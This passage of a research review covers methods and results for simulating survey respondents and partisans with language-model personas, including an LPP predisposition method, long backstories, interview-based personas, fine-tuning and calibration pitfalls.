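2. Assign a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
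3. Rate six values, such as tradition and personal success, as not very, somewhat or very important, with equal probability.
4. For every issue in the survey, state how the persona's views compare with those of most people who share its politics.
5. Ask the questions, then sharpen the answers so that the persona gives nearly the same one each time.
6. Calibrate the answers to published results.

Step 4 follows Converse's argument that people who pay little attention to politics have the least connected opinions. For each issue, the researchers draw a random number *z* from a standard bell curve. The persona's view is "about the same" as that of its political peers if |*z*| is below 0.4*k*, "somewhat" more liberal or conservative if it is between 0.4*k* and 1.2*k*, and "noticeably" so if it is higher. The value of *k* is 0.6 for low engagement and 1.6 for medium engagement, while highly engaged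 personas get no disagreements. Personas with low engagement therefore differ noticeably from their peers on 47% of issues, compared with 5% for those with medium engagement.

One of the personas is a college-educated white man in his thirties, a liberal and a strong Democrat. He was randomly assigned low political engagement, so the prompt describes him as someone who rarely follows politics and forms opinions issue by issue. He highly values fairness and independent thinking. He is noticeably more liberal than his peers on bank regulation but noticeably more conservative on taxes.

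Suppose a survey asks this persona about a tax cut. These invented figures show how its answer might develop:

| | Oppose | Neither | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| With predispositions | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| After sharpening | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| After calibration | 2% | 26% | 72% |

The sharpening has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.15.

For the last row, suppose 40% of simulated Democrats now support the cut, 20% choose neither and 40% oppose it, while the real figures are 30%, 20% and 50%. Calibration turns a quarter of the "support" answers into "neither" and half of the original "neither" answers into "oppose", which makes the totals match the real figures. It applies the same rule to every Democrat, so personas that were more supportive than others remain so, but it also brings back some randomness.

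### How well the method works

Because random answers weaken correlations, Bang and colleagues compared LPP with six other kinds of persona, all at 90% of human reliability. The table shows the typical error in the correlation between two questions, calculated from their totals. The last column compares two samples of real people.

| | LPP | Best alternative | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online survey | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
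| Qwen, GSS | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Gemma, online survey | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, GSS | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, spending survey | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

LPP had the smallest error in all six cases, though its advantage on the spending survey could be due to chance. Its errors were still 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as those between two human samples. Qwen's personas also became about as stable as people, switching sides in 7.4% of cases, compared with 8.1%.

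Most of the gain in correlations came from the disagreements. When Bang and colleagues replaced all the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines, the error rose by 25% for Qwen and 36% for Gemma, so the longer prompt did not explain the improvement.

The method has several limits:

- The prompt has to name every issue. When it stated disagreements on only three of five, Qwen's opinions on the other two were as over-correlated as before.
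- GPT-6.1-Sol applied each disagreement to every question on the same subject, which made those answers twice as correlated as people's. After calibration by party, a simple instruction to allow for mixed views worked better.
- The disagreements are random, so LPP can't identify which real Democrats want lower taxes.

The main results also rely on knowing how each party answered the same questions, so LPP is better suited to studying how known opinions fit together than to predicting the result of a new poll. But an older survey may be enough, since LPP still had the smallest error at human-level reliability when the 2024 GSS simulation was calibrated to 2022 results.

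### Long life stories and views of the other side

Real partisans have mistaken beliefs about each other, and a faithful simulation should reproduce them. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues measured this with three gaps:

- The **hostility gap** is the difference between how a party's members and its opponents rate its morality, intelligence and other traits.
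- The **subversion gap** is the difference between how willing opponents think a party is to undermine democracy and how willing its own members think it is.
- The **meta-perception gap** is the difference between how people think the other side rates the parties and how it really does.

Researchers had base models answer up to ten open-ended interview questions, beginning with the simulated person's life story. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained irrelevant text such as computer code. This produced about 41,000 backstories, which averaged around 2,100 words when they covered all ten questions. The researchers then used a demographic questionnaire to match each backstory to a similar human respondent.

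They compared the answers with people's using the Wasserstein distance, and report improvements of up to 87%. Here are the hostility gaps for one base model, Mixtral 8x22B, and for GPT-4o personas that used written reflections by simulated experts:

| | Gap, Democrats | Gap, Republicans | Effect size, Democrats | Effect size, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
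| Mixtral, list of traits | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral, short backstory | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral, long backstory | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, expert reflections | 1.26 | 1.49 | 3.63 | 3.76 |

With only a list of traits, Mixtral's personas were less than half as hostile as real partisans, whereas simulated partisans are usually exaggerated. Long backstories brought the partisan gap to about 80% of its real size. GPT-4o's gaps were at least as accurate, but its answers varied so little that the effect sizes (the gap divided by the spread of the answers) were about 65% too large.

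Results on the other gaps were less consistent. Qwen2.5 72B's distance from real Democrats on meta-perceptions was 0.031 with long backstories and 0.058 with the best alternative method. For Republicans, long backstories (0.079) were hardly better than a short biography (0.080).

This seems to conflict with Li, Chen and colleagues' finding that details invented by a model pushed simulated elections to the left. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, blame instruction tuning, which they argue makes invented people too agreeable and successful. Checking for contradictions also helped in a test by Kang and colleagues, cutting the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

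Moon and colleagues also tested whether long backstories make personas behave more like real partisans. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, and partisans tend to give more to their own side. This favouritism was within 7% of the level found in a 2019 human study when Mixtral personas had long backstories, but more than 25% too weak when they had short biographies. Long backstories helped less consistently in the trust game, where players also have to guess how much the other person will return.

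### Interviews with real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used real people's life stories. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed several surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey (GSS). The researchers left those answers out of the prompt and excluded questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

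| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographics, including politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were barely more useful than guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone (59.3%). Combining interviews and survey answers closed more than half of the gap to people's own consistency.

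It also made the simulated public less rigid:

| | Demographics | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Variance on the main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

Interviews may not need to last two hours. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. But the content has to be relevant. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten GSS questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The extra information from the interviews did not improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money.

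### Fine-tuning on human records

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the GSS questions. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, and the fine-tuned model reduced the distortions more than Claude did. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached 62.2%, so training was no substitute for detailed information about each person.

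This approach needs other people's answers to the same questions the researcher wants the model to answer. When those are available, a simpler method may be almost as good. Decision trees trained on demographics and survey answers were right 72.6% of the time.

Meeting records provide a different kind of training data. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned three models on transcripts from an American appeals court, an American school board and a New Zealand council. A classifier trained to recognise each speaker accepted 59% of Llama 3.1 70B's statements as genuine after fine-tuning, up from 38%. (Both versions used labels for actions such as proposing a motion.)

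However, a simulated speaker can sound like a real one without making decisions like them. In the same comparison, the simulated speakers' votes matched their stated positions less often after fine-tuning (74%, down from 93%), though these figures varied a lot between settings. Merrill and Srivastava did not measure whether the simulated speakers changed their opinions as the real ones had.

### When more information doesn't help

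Large amounts of personal data can improve a simulation very little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared people with their "digital twins" on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full data, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information. The average correlation between people and their twins rose from 0.15 with demographics to 0.20 with the full data, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation between people.

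These results probably differ from Park and colleagues' because the 500 questions were less relevant to the answers being predicted. Most of the questions concerned personality, thinking skills and economic choices, while the new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Park and colleagues used social surveys and interviews to predict answers to another social survey.

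Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested relevance directly. They used a survey of 564 Americans about 64 disputed claims, which statistical analysis had sorted into nine clusters of related beliefs. They then told the model one of a person's beliefs and had it predict others, on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". These are GPT-3.5's average errors:

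| | Supernatural claims | Partisan claims | All nine clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 2.58 | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| Plus a belief from another cluster | 2.26 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| Plus a belief from the same cluster | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Adding a person's belief about whether people can talk to the dead to a persona halved the model's error on other supernatural claims. Adding their view on whether gun laws reduce deaths hardly helped with other partisan claims, probably because the persona's demographics already included political leaning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 produced a similar pattern.

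Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, similarly found that the past opinions of 5,775 users of a debating website were clearly more useful than demographics for predicting their views on cars and travel, but not on politics. The demographics again included political ideology.

Information therefore helps a model simulate a partisan when it shows where that person departs from their party. Adding a typical Democratic opinion to a persona already labelled "Democrat" gives the model little new information. Long interviews and broad surveys can reveal real departures, whereas the departures in LPP are invented.

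### Verasight's tests

The polling firm Verasight has published several studies of simulated respondents. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail, although it also reports where they succeed.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) built personas from 1,500 respondents and tested versions that added voting records, an opinion about tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and GPT-5. The fullest version was the least accurate on Donald Trump's approval rating and was off by 11.3 points on immigration opinion. The best version for voting intentions was within one point of the real result, but no version was best on all three questions.

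In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 people from census data, estimated each person's politics using data from about 15,000 survey respondents, and had GPT-5.4 give a probability for each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 1.8 points for voting intentions, 2.1 for Trump's approval, and 12.8 for how much people had heard about recent American military action in Venezuela.

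Across all 16 questions, the error averaged 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Unusually, the simulated parties' answers were too close together. One possible reason is that separate statistical models estimated each persona's party, ideology and past vote, which could create too many unlikely combinations, such as conservative Democrats who voted for Trump.

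Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error by only 0.1 points, and adding a second company's model made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the error this time, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news made most answers worse, because personas treated national opinion as an instruction on how to answer.

### Correct percentages can hide wrong reasoning

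Morris and colleagues also improved the results by moving the personas' answers halfway towards the model's direct estimate of national opinion. But the final percentages come partly from that estimate, so their accuracy is weaker evidence that the personas are realistic.

Calibration to real survey results has the same problem in a stronger form, because it guarantees the right percentages even if the answers behind them are wrong. Suppose 60% of real Republicans support a farm subsidy because they worry about food imports, while simulated Republicans support it because the model associates farmers with Republicans. Calibration makes the simulated figure 60% too. If a report then shows that imports have fallen, real support may drop while simulated support stays the same.

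Bang and colleagues tested calibrated personas on opinion change using the spending survey, in which some respondents had received a news message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. They fitted the calibration to personas that received no message, then applied the same adjustment to the others. The table shows the average effect of a message on opinion about its own subject, in human standard deviations:

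| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary personas | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary personas, calibrated | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| LPP | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| LPP, calibrated | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Calibration corrected the starting percentages but slightly increased the overreaction. LPP reduced the overreaction, but even without calibration its personas reacted three to four times as strongly as real people.

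Park and colleagues found a similar partial improvement in five psychology experiments, on subjects such as blame and fairness. Personas with only demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and adding interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. The simulations predicted which experiments had larger effects much better than they predicted the size of those effects, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to be confident in this.

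The studies of long backstories, related beliefs and meeting records did not compare simulated and human opinion change. No published study seems to have tested interview-based personas in a political deliberation against a matching human group. Such a test could build personas from the participants' own interviews, give people and personas the same arguments, and check whether each persona's opinion changes when the matching participant's does.
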